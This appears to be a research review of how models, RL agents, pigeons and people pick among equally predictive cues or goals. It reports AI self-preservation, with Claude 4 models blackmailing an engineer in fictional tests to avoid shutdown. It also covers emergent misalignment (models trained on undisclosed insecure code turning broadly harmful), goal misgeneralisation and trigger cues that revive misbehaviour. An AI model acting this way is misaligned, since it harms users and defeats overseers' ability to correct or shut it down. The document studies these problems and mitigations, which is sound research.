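Sentiment and topic are equally predictive only within the review prompt. GPT-3's pretraining data may have included many reviews alongside ratings, and far fewer sorted into films and restaurants. Its preference for sentiment could come from that data, from sentiment being easier to extract, or from both. Outside researchers mostly do not know what text commercial models were trained on, and cannot test its influence by removing some of it and retraining the models. Si and colleagues reached no conclusion about how the preferences arose. Their comparison of two GPT-3 versions does not isolate the effect of instruction training, because the versions also differed in their pretraining data.

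Researchers who train small models themselves can control the earlier data. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models first on text in one language, then on English text that did not show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. For half of the models, the first text included sentences that settled the question, such as ones with a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb. For the other half, the researchers removed those sentences.

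The table shows how often the models preferred the grammatical version of an English test sentence in which the two rules conflict. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| First language | Without the revealing sentences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Earlier evidence therefore affected which rule the models applied to later ambiguous text, but only slightly when the language changed. On a smaller set of naturally occurring sentences, the revealing German sentences lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

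Much of the effect depended on shared vocabulary. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used English in both stages but gave its words different internal codes in the second, the benefit disappeared, although the grammar was identical. So even a complete record of a model's pretraining text might not be enough to predict which rule it would adopt, because evidence for a rule in one part of the data may not influence how the model learns from another.

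## Which goal or trait a model learns when several fit

Training can be ambiguous about behaviour as well as labels. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. If two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, the rewards cannot show which one the designer intended. Fine-tuning an assistant on examples can be similarly ambiguous, because harmful answers on one task fit both "behave badly on this task" and "behave badly in general".

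### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the best-known experiment on ambiguous goals, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and was the only source of reward. An agent that learned to go right therefore earned the same reward as one that learned to go to the coin.

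When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

Counting coins can hide the failure, because an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

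Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Randomising just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level still learned to find coins anywhere.

Rare exceptions will not always be enough. Suppose that the proxy and the intended goal lead to different results in one level in a thousand, and that the reward per level is at most 1. An agent that pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.001 of reward on average, so training has little reason to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for average reward is vulnerable in this way, and proposes minimising the largest regret instead:

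minimise, over policies, the maximum over levels of (best possible reward − the agent's expected reward)

Even one rare level now matters if the proxy fails badly on it. Group DRO similarly minimises the loss on the worst-performing group of images. But if no available level separates the two goals, both have the same regret, so it remains ambiguous which one the model will learn.

### Corners, colours and keys

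Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It kept using location as a proxy even when the cheese's position had varied within a small region around the corner during training, which made location an imperfect proxy.

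In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When the researchers then offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this apparent preference for colour over shape in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and concluded that the agents learned to detect the object through one of the image's colour channels. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different seed could change the preference. Yellow pixels have high values in the red and green channels, whereas red pixels have a high value only in the red one, so an agent that used the green channel would find the gem and miss the red line without having learned anything about yellow.

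A third game shows how an agent can learn to pursue the means to a reward as a goal in itself. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

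### Predicting goals from training history

These experiments show that an agent can adopt a proxy, but not how to predict which one. Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

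Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, unlike in the maze with the yellow gem. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model inspired by psychological theories of associative learning. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal reaches a target value V. In the simplest version, where features start at zero and do not affect one another, the goal's features share V in proportion to the square of their salience, as the two cues did in the linear network. If V is 5, and every shape has a salience of 2 and every colour a salience of 1, training on a red cross makes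 "cross" worth 4 and "red" worth 1. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the ring starts at 1 because it is red. Training splits the missing 4 points in the same proportions, which gives "ring" 3.2 and raises "red" to 1.8. The red ring is now worth 5, but the red cross is worth 5.8. The model makes an object's odds of being chosen proportional to e^value, so it predicts that the agent will choose its old goal over its latest one 69 per cent of the time.

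The full model allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. With 57 fitted numbers shared across 298 agents, it predicted preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tested. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a model that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explained little of the variation. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which is a significant limitation given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's findings.

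### Narrow and general misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned assistants on examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, which the user had not asked for, and did not mention the flaws. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues call this spread from a narrow task to general misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

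Two control datasets help to explain this broad misalignment. In the first, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. In the second, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this dataset also behaved well on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the general misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggest that the original examples imply malicious intent, whereas a teacher's request provides an innocent reason for the same answer.

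A model could have fitted the original examples by misbehaving only when it writes code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) argued in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* that the general solution is easier to learn. They compared the two solutions by efficiency, which is how well a solution fits the training answers with a small change to the weights, and by stability, which is how well it still fits them when the weights are slightly disturbed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that this work found the general solution much easier to reach on such measures.

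Efficiency matters because gradient descent tends to end near its starting point. In the earlier linear example, if the general tendency to misbehave has strength 2 and the tendency to misbehave only in code has strength 1, the general tendency supplies 0.8 of the bad behaviour in code. It is also active in every other conversation. Real models are far more complicated, but this shows how a general trait can grow even when no training example requires it outside code.

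Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. No schedule clearly improved the model's behaviour on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. This result agrees with Turner and Soligo's account, but it covers only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule is a weak way to push a model away from an easy solution.

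Harmful intent may also be only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but training on the most upvoted ones caused some too. Fine-tuning on almost anything may partly erase an assistant's earlier safety training.

Other studies question how robust the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples removed the misalignment almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on differences in answer length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure does not distinguish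 misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### Giving the model another explanation

If an innocent reason in the request can keep a model from learning a general trait, developers can supply one deliberately. In *inoculation prompting*, the training examples include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, which developers leave out when the model is in use.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with mathematics problems whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both traits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

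The method works by creating an ambiguity. With the instruction in every example, "always speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to" fit the data equally well. The model already does the second, so the examples give it little reason to change. In the linear example, suppose that the instruction alone produces a share p of the behaviour. Training then has to supply only the rest, and the general tendency ends at

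0.8 × (1 − p)

An instruction that produces 90 per cent of the behaviour reduces the general tendency from 0.8 to 0.08.

This account predicts that instructions which elicit the behaviour more strongly before training will prevent it better afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two effects in four tests. In one test, the researchers trained a model to rate restaurant reviews on data where every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and all others had a low one. An instruction to rate reviews that mention ambiance higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious cue on test reviews where the correlation was reversed. Instructions about an irrelevant cue, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

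Tan and colleagues also tested the account by teaching a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on examples that began with "You are Bob." and had Spanish answers in capitals. The name now worked as an inoculation. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment with a character called Alice, who spoke in capitals.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the emergent misalignment, or general misbehaviour, caused by training on insecure code, though the model still learned to write such code. It also reduced the emergent misalignment caused by a dataset of odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

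To use the method, developers have to know which behaviour they want to prevent. Small differences in the wording of the instruction can also matter. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the model's activations instead of the prompt. Researchers find a direction v in the activations that corresponds to the unwanted concept, then remove it during fine-tuning. If v has length 1, an activation h becomes

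h − (h · v)v

The model now has to fit the examples without that direction. In the linear example, this corresponds to removing the general tendency, so the code-specific one must produce all of the behaviour. The method requires no change to the training examples, but researchers must find the right direction. If other directions also encode the concept, the model may learn it through those.

### Cues that bring the behaviour back

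A model that behaves well on standard questions may have learned to misbehave only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues tested for this by adding reminders of the training data to ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Reminder in the test | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Write the answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
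| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for legitimate purposes | The answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The second row changes the interpretation of the earlier result with the teacher's request. GPT-4.1 had still learned to misbehave, but the innocent reason had tied the misbehaviour to a context. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect.

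Inoculation can have the same result. In one experiment, the training data gave the assistant Hitler's tastes and biography, and the inoculation instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without this instruction but did so nearly every time with it, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the behaviour back, so the models were responding partly to the instruction's wording, not just its meaning.

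Later studies found the same pattern. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), negating an inoculation instruction often still produced misaligned answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt recovers more of the behaviour when the activations it produces are closer to those produced by the inoculated training examples. Activation similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than text similarity did.

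Inoculation may still be worthwhile. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers. Under the exact training instruction, the model then gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had written the false answers itself, compared with 21.6 per cent if another model had written them. With self-written answers, instructions with similar or opposite wording no longer triggered any misalignment.

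### Training that carried over to new situations

Models can also learn good behaviour too narrowly. Anthropic had found that, in fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this, mostly on older Claude models, by measuring how often a model took a harmful option, such as blackmail or sabotaging research.

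They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant in a very similar situation did not take the harmful option. The rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and explained its decision, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

A very different dataset produced the same improvement with 1/28 as much text. In its examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant was not tempted and used no tools, yet training on its advice changed how the model acted in its own dilemmas. The model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained directly on situations like the tests.

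One explanation is that examples of good conduct fit both "do not blackmail in stories like this" and "act ethically", whereas examples with reasons also require the model to produce the reasons, which it cannot do from a narrow rule against blackmail. The quality of the reasons mattered too. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19 per cent. The experiments do not establish how the model represents the reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain several results.

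They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though they did not describe the test situations. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues also report the reverse of inoculation, in which training on examples of good behaviour lowered misalignment more when a ruthless instruction came before them. In the linear example, an instruction that pushes against the behaviour makes p negative, which leaves more for training to supply.

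### A goal or a bundle of responses

An agent that seems to "want" to reach the end of a level may have learned only responses, such as moving right and jumping over obstacles, that happen to lead there. The definition of goal misgeneralisation requires only that the agent appear to pursue a goal.

The CoinRun agent gives some reason to doubt that a model learns a single goal. Its actor chose moves, and its critic estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it should have stopped at the wall, but it went through all 114 times. No single goal describes both the actor and the critic, and "keep moving right" describes the actor as well as any goal does.

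The first maze is better evidence that the agent learned a goal. The route to the corner differed between mazes and could lead away from the corner, so a habit of moving up and right would often fail. A harder test would block the route with an obstacle that the agent had learned to remove elsewhere, for a different reward. An agent that pursues the corner should remove the obstacle, while one whose responses are tied to the original maze probably would not.

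Langosco and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares how probable an agent's path is under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the second is that it follows fixed responses to whatever is in the next square. A path to the goal's old location was about eight million times more probable under the first assumption, but the researchers had written the paths themselves to test the method. A richer set of responses, such as one move for every position in the maze, could also produce a path to a fixed location, so the result depends on how complicated a set of responses the tester allows.

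Brown and Young checked whether agents' choices were consistent. If an agent chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time, and B over C 80 per cent of the time, their test predicts that it will choose A over C 94 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. This rules out erratic behaviour, but an agent that had a fixed attraction to each colour and shape and did no planning would also pass.

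One useful way to test for a general trait in an assistant is to change one response and see whether others change with it. If one trait produces many kinds of misbehaviour, correcting misbehaviour in one setting should reduce it in others. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on advice reduced misbehaviour elsewhere, but models trained on situations like the tests still misbehaved in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the tests. Whether a model's conduct behaves like a single trait may therefore depend on its training.

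## Animals and people taught with redundant cues

In *Attention in the Pigeon* (1961), George Reynolds sometimes gave two pigeons food for pecking at a white triangle on a red background, but never for pecking at a white circle on a green background. Red and the triangle predicted food equally well, and both birds learned to tell the two pictures apart.

Reynolds then showed the birds the two colours and the two shapes separately. Although both birds had received the same training and performed the task well, one pecked almost only at red and the other almost only at the triangle. According to *Multiple feature use in pigeons’ category discrimination*, much of the older research on pigeons used this design, in which every dimension predicts reward equally and perfectly.

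In their 1976 re-evaluation of the experiment, Donald Wilkie and Michael Masson raised the possibility that a bird that doesn't peck at the triangle may still have learned something about it. One way to check is to start rewarding pecks at the neglected shapes. If the bird has learned that the triangle went with food, it should take up pecking at the triangle faster than at the circle. A 1979 follow-up, summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *Attention in the pigeon*, found that weak elements of the rewarded picture could encourage pecking, but weak elements of the unrewarded picture rarely suppressed it. Reynolds's test is therefore better evidence of what each bird relied on than of what it had learned. The same distinction applies to networks that represent a digit but don't use it.

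Pigeons trained with redundant cues can mostly favour the same one. *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons’ Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli* describes six birds that chose between seeds laid out as a "z" and seeds laid out as a plus sign. When researchers dyed one pattern red and the other blue, correct choices rose to 98 per cent within four sessions. When the researchers then mixed red and blue seeds in both patterns, the birds tended to peck at the colour that had earned a reward, almost regardless of the pattern, and resisted retraining. Each seed had a colour but only the whole group had a pattern, which may have made colour much more available to a bird that pecks at one seed at a time.

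### Six pigeons and two perfect solutions

Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, followed six pigeons individually through a categorisation task. Each picture had five coloured circles in a ring. One circle's colour always indicated the right category. Each of the other four was right in three quarters of the pictures, and in every picture three of them indicated the right category and one the wrong category. A bird could be right every time by using the fully reliable circle or by following the majority of the other four.

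All six birds reached 90 per cent accuracy, the fastest in 5 days and the slowest in 36. In the conflict test, the perfect circle pointed to one category and three of the other four circles pointed to the opposite one. On average, the birds followed the perfect circle 76 per cent of the time, but the figures for three of the birds were 94, 53 and 36 per cent.

To estimate how each bird divided its attention, Castro and colleagues used the generalised context model, which assumes that a learner compares each new picture with the training pictures it remembers. Each circle m has an attention weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The distance d between two pictures is the total weight of the circles on which they differ, and

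similarity = e^(−3d)

P(category A) = similarity to the A pictures / similarity to all pictures

The researchers summarised the weights by their normalised entropy, −Σ w·log(w) / log(5), which is 0 if all the attention goes to one circle and 1 if it is spread evenly. The table shows what the model predicts in the conflict test for three ways of dividing attention, assuming no bias towards either category.

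| Attention | Entropy | Choices that follow the perfect circle |
|---|---|---|
| All on the perfect circle | 0 | 95% |
| Equal on all five circles | 1 | 49% |
| Equal on the four imperfect circles | 0.86 | 30% |

The six birds' entropies covered nearly this whole range. One was 0, another was 0.22, and the other four were between 0.49 and 0.87. A bird can have low entropy without having found the best cue. Early in training, two birds had an entropy of 0 because they were concentrating on one of the imperfect circles.

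Where the birds pecked generally agreed with these estimates. The bird that followed the perfect circle least in the conflict test never pecked at it, even after weeks of training. Another bird learned the task in five days while spreading its pecks over several circles, so quick learning did not require a narrow focus.

Testing may also have changed what the birds learned. The two birds that started with an imperfect circle began to peck at the perfect one only after their first test sessions, which included pictures with the perfect circle alone. Castro and colleagues suspect these pictures were crucial to the switch. Animals may keep learning during a test, unlike a network whose weights have been frozen.

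Only half of Castro and colleagues' pigeons concentrated on the perfect circle, so they disagree with other researchers who have argued that a single feature tends to control pigeons' choices in complex tasks. *Categorization* describes another result that counts against a general preference for single cues. Eight pigeons that had to sort striped patches by either the width or the tilt of the stripes learned as fast as eight that had to combine the two.

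### People who learn one cue and people who learn both

Clement (1972), in *Evidence for serial learning of multiple cues in concept identification*, had students sort slides into two categories, with a light coming on after each correct answer. The slides varied in colour, shape, the direction of some lines and the position of a dot. Two of these properties were redundant cues to the category, and the other two were irrelevant. After a student gave 15 correct answers in a row, Clement asked for the rule and then showed slides with only one property each. Judging by their written answers, 18 of the 46 students had learned both cues and 28 had learned only one.

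Tom Trabasso and Gordon Bower had proposed a theory of such results in their 1968 book *Attention in Learning*. They assumed that a learner draws a sample of s properties to consider, eliminates those that give wrong answers, and draws again after an error. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities that any one draw picks cue 1 or cue 2. The predicted shares of people who learn only cue 1, only cue 2 or both are

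P₁ = a₁(1 − a₂)^(s−1) / (a₁ + a₂)

P₂ = a₂(1 − a₁)^(s−1) / (a₁ + a₂)

P₁₂ = 1 − P₁ − P₂

In the first equation, a₁/(a₁ + a₂) is the chance that the draw that solves the problem is cue 1 rather than cue 2. The remaining factor is the chance that none of the other s − 1 draws is cue 2. Suppose all four properties are equally noticeable, so that a₁ and a₂ are both 0.25. If people consider one property at a time, nobody learns both cues. If they sample two at a time, 25 per cent learn both, and if they sample three, 44 per cent do.

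Learners who pick up only one cue should more often pick up the more noticeable one. If a₁ is 0.4, a₂ is 0.2 and people draw three properties, 43 per cent should learn only the first cue, 12 per cent only the second and 45 per cent both.

One of Trabasso and Bower's results did not fit this theory. After ten correct answers in a row, 17 per cent of people had learned both cues, but after 50 more trials 46 per cent had. Under the theory, people who make no errors should never draw a new sample, so the share should not have risen. Trabasso and Bower therefore added a probability that people keep testing new properties while answering correctly.

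To find out when people learn the second cue, Clement had another 46 students press a button when they thought they had solved the problem, state their rule and then continue. Only 5 named both cues at that point, compared with 19 at the end. In the version of the theory with four equally noticeable properties, 5 out of 46 corresponds to an average sample of about 1.4 properties, so most of the students who named both cues by the end seem to have found one first and noticed the other later.

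Such reports can miss some learning. At the end, five students in this group wrote down only one cue but classified the single-property slides by both. Even if the reports at the moment of solution had also missed five students who knew both cues, only 10 would have known both then, compared with 24 at the end.

This later learning is hard to explain if only errors drive learning. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, learning stops once the cues together predict the outcome, but many of these people learned a second cue after they had stopped making mistakes. They may still have been curious about the slides or wanted to check their rule.

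### Overshadowing

To measure overshadowing, a researcher compares learning about a cue that appeared alongside another during training with learning about a similar cue that appeared alone. Without this comparison, weak learning about the first cue might only show that it is hard to learn.

Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay (2023), in *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning*, review evidence that the more salient of two cues usually gains more control over behaviour. A loud tone, for example, can overshadow a faint noise. When two cues are equally salient, they gain similar control and overshadowing is weaker. In some experiments on taste aversion, fear and navigation, however, animals learned more about a cue when a more salient one accompanied it. Learning theories have had difficulty predicting which of the two effects will occur.

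In one set of experiments, people learned to predict an outcome from colours, Chinese characters, or characters on coloured squares. None of the participants knew Chinese, and the researchers expected colour to be easier to process. Different groups of 40 people saw the cues for one, three or nine seconds. Exposure time generally made little difference to overshadowing, although people who saw the cues for one second learned mostly about colour.

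Earlier experience had a larger effect. In a second experiment, some people first completed a task in which either only colour or only the characters were relevant. Overshadowing was then weaker for new cues of the relevant kind but not for cues of the other kind. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh had explained such effects by proposing that animals learn to pay attention to good predictors. Salience therefore depends on the learner's history as well as on the cue, just as pretraining can make a cue more available to a network.

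### What the category is called

The name of a category can also influence which cue people use. *Redundant Relevant Cues* outlines an experiment by Michael Pazzani in which the training examples fitted two rules, one that the balloons in the category were yellow and the other that somebody had stretched them. The category was called "alpha" for one group and "inflate" for the other. Pazzani expected the "inflate" group to concentrate on stretching, because stretching a balloon makes it easier to blow up, and the "alpha" group to vary in which cue they used.

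That was a prediction, but Edgell, Neace and colleagues measured an effect of names on cue use in *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*. Students diagnosed imaginary patients as having disease X or disease O. The test results appeared as a circle or triangle that was red or blue, and large or small. Two of the three properties were relevant, and each indicated the right disease 70 per cent of the time. These two cues were equally predictive but not redundant, because they varied independently.

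The researchers measured how much each cue influenced the students' answers after more than 300 trials. A value of 0 means the student ignored the cue, and 0.5 means the cue completely determined the answers. A student whose answers matched the cue's real predictivity would score 0.2.

| Relevant cues | Influence when a circle usually meant O | Influence when a circle usually meant X |
|---|---|---|
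| Colour and shape | 0.130 and 0.153 | 0.149 and 0.041 |
| Shape and size | 0.132 and 0.058 | 0.027 and 0.058 |
| Colour and size | 0.158 and 0.083 | 0.109 and 0.057 |

Students used shape much less when the circle went with X instead of O, probably because a circle resembles the letter O. Reversing the meanings of colour and size did not significantly change the influence of those cues. Even an apparently neutral label can therefore favour one cue.

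In the first version, size had less influence than shape or colour when paired with either, although the cues were equally predictive. An earlier study had found these three properties equally salient when only one was relevant. A ranking of single cues may therefore not predict how much people will rely on each cue in a pair.

Edgell and colleagues had earlier suggested that people use some cues less because they remember them less accurately. If someone misremembers the size of the figure on 10 per cent of trials, a size cue that is right 70 per cent of the time will seem right only 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30). A less available cue would therefore seem less predictive than a more available one, even if the two are equally predictive in the data. Later experiments by John Kruschke and Mark Johansen contradicted this explanation and supported a model in which cues compete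 for limited attention.

### People and networks with the same new objects

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) gave people and networks the same new objects to classify. Each object consisted of small coloured patches grouped into five straight segments, whose arrangement defined its shape. The objects fell into five categories, and in every experiment shape and one other cue each predicted the category perfectly. The other cue was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

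Each experiment had 25 participants, who learned from 300 training pictures with feedback. The researchers then tested them on pictures with both cues, pictures with the cues in conflict, and pictures with each cue alone. They gave the same kinds of test to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

People followed shape when the other cue was a patch, a segment or the average patch size. When they had only the other cue, they scored between 20 and 24 per cent, no better than guessing. The network learned something about shape but favoured the other cue in all these experiments.

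In further experiments, the researchers scrambled the shape in 20 per cent of the training pictures but kept the other cue in every picture. Shape never indicated the wrong category, but someone who used only shape would have to guess on the scrambled pictures and could expect to get 84 per cent right overall. People still followed shape in these three pairings, while the network now relied almost entirely on the other cue.

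Not all of these results show a preference, because people could not learn some of the cues at all. Malhotra and colleagues removed the consistent shape and tested each remaining cue by itself.

| Only cue to the category | People's accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average patch size | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Position and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

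The network learned all four cues, but people did not improve on the last two when the researchers told them what to look for and showed each picture for three seconds instead of one. So when people followed shape instead of a segment's colour, they were not choosing between two cues they could easily have learned. The patch-size experiment is better evidence of a preference, because people could learn that cue to some extent but ignored it when shape was available.

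Malhotra and colleagues also tested a network pretrained on the repainted photographs that had increased shape bias in earlier work. It relied more on shape in the new task. Unlike the people, however, it still relied mainly on the other cue when that cue was more predictive, even when the researchers froze every layer except the last.

The comparison between people and the network is not completely equal, because each person saw 300 training pictures, whereas the network trained repeatedly on 2,000 until its loss stopped falling. People also had a lifetime's experience of objects. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for every difference. They think people might switch to a more predictive cue, such as patch size, after much more training, although nobody switched cues during the experiments.

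### Preferring a feature and preferring a rule

Whether a learner prefers colour or shape is separate from how many features it uses. Dasgupta and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing three training sets. The table adapts their design to the red circles and blue squares, with colour as the intended cue. In each case, the test picture is a red square and the intended answer is 1.

| Training condition | Labelled 1 | Labelled 0 |
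|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Red circles | Blue squares |
| Zero shot | Red circles | Blue circles |
| Partial exposure | Red circles | Blue squares and blue circles |

The cue-conflict condition measures which feature a learner prefers. In the zero-shot condition, squares are new and only colour has varied, so almost any sensible learner should answer 1 for a red square. In the partial-exposure condition, the blue circles rule out shape alone as the rule. The rules "red" and "red and round" both still fit, but only "red" gives the answer 1 for a red square.

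A learner that prefers rules with few features should choose "red". An *exemplar-based* learner instead compares the red square with the training pictures. It finds a match in colour with the red circles and a match in shape with the blue squares, so it may be undecided. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure

feature bias = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

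A small language network was trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The other feature was whether the review contained the word "film". On the unseen combination, the network's accuracy was 19.7 per cent after cue conflict, 84 per cent after zero shot and 30.1 per cent after partial exposure. Its feature bias was therefore −0.3, towards the word "film", and its exemplar bias was 0.54.

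The preference for "film" probably explains part of the second figure. To separate the two biases, the researchers trained image networks on several pairs of features in celebrity photographs. The exemplar bias depended on which feature was easier to learn, but it remained when the two features were equally easy to learn.

This bias can make additional data harmful. A network trained to tell men from women classified 60 per cent of blond men correctly when its training photographs included blond women, and 75 per cent when the researchers left blond women out. The additional photographs made blond hair look like evidence that a person was a woman, even though they were consistent with the right rule.

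Dasgupta and colleagues did not test people on these tasks. Based on earlier psychology research, they expected people to follow shape after cue conflict and to use the one-feature rule after partial exposure. Some pigeons followed the majority of the circles, and some students learned two cues, which suggests that the balance between rules and overall similarity can vary between individuals as well as between species and networks.

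### When the average describes nobody

In the remaining experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, the alternative to shape was the colour of the whole figure, which people can learn easily. On average, people seemed to use both cues, but individual scores showed that 12 mainly followed shape and 13 mainly followed colour.

The next table shows what such a group's average can look like, assuming that people always answer correctly when they can see the cue they are using and guess among the five categories when they can't.

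| Group of 25 people | Shape answers in conflict | Accuracy with shape alone | Accuracy with colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 always use shape and 13 always use colour | 48% | 58% | 62% |
| Everyone knows both cues and is evenly split in conflicts | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone picks one cue at random for each picture, shape 48% of the time | 48% | 58% | 62% |

The conflict test alone can hardly distinguish these groups. Adding single-cue tests identifies the group in the second row, but separating the other two requires individual scores, as it does for networks trained from different seeds.

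When the researchers made colour more predictive than shape, 7 of 25 new participants followed shape, down from 12 in the earlier group. The drop might mean that some people respond to predictivity, but with groups this small it could also be chance.

Averaging can also hide differences between animals in a statistical test. Castro and colleagues' pigeons were right 93 per cent of the time on ordinary pictures and followed the perfect circle in 76 per cent of conflicts. The drop was not statistically significant, because the conflict hardly affected some birds but greatly changed the answers of others.

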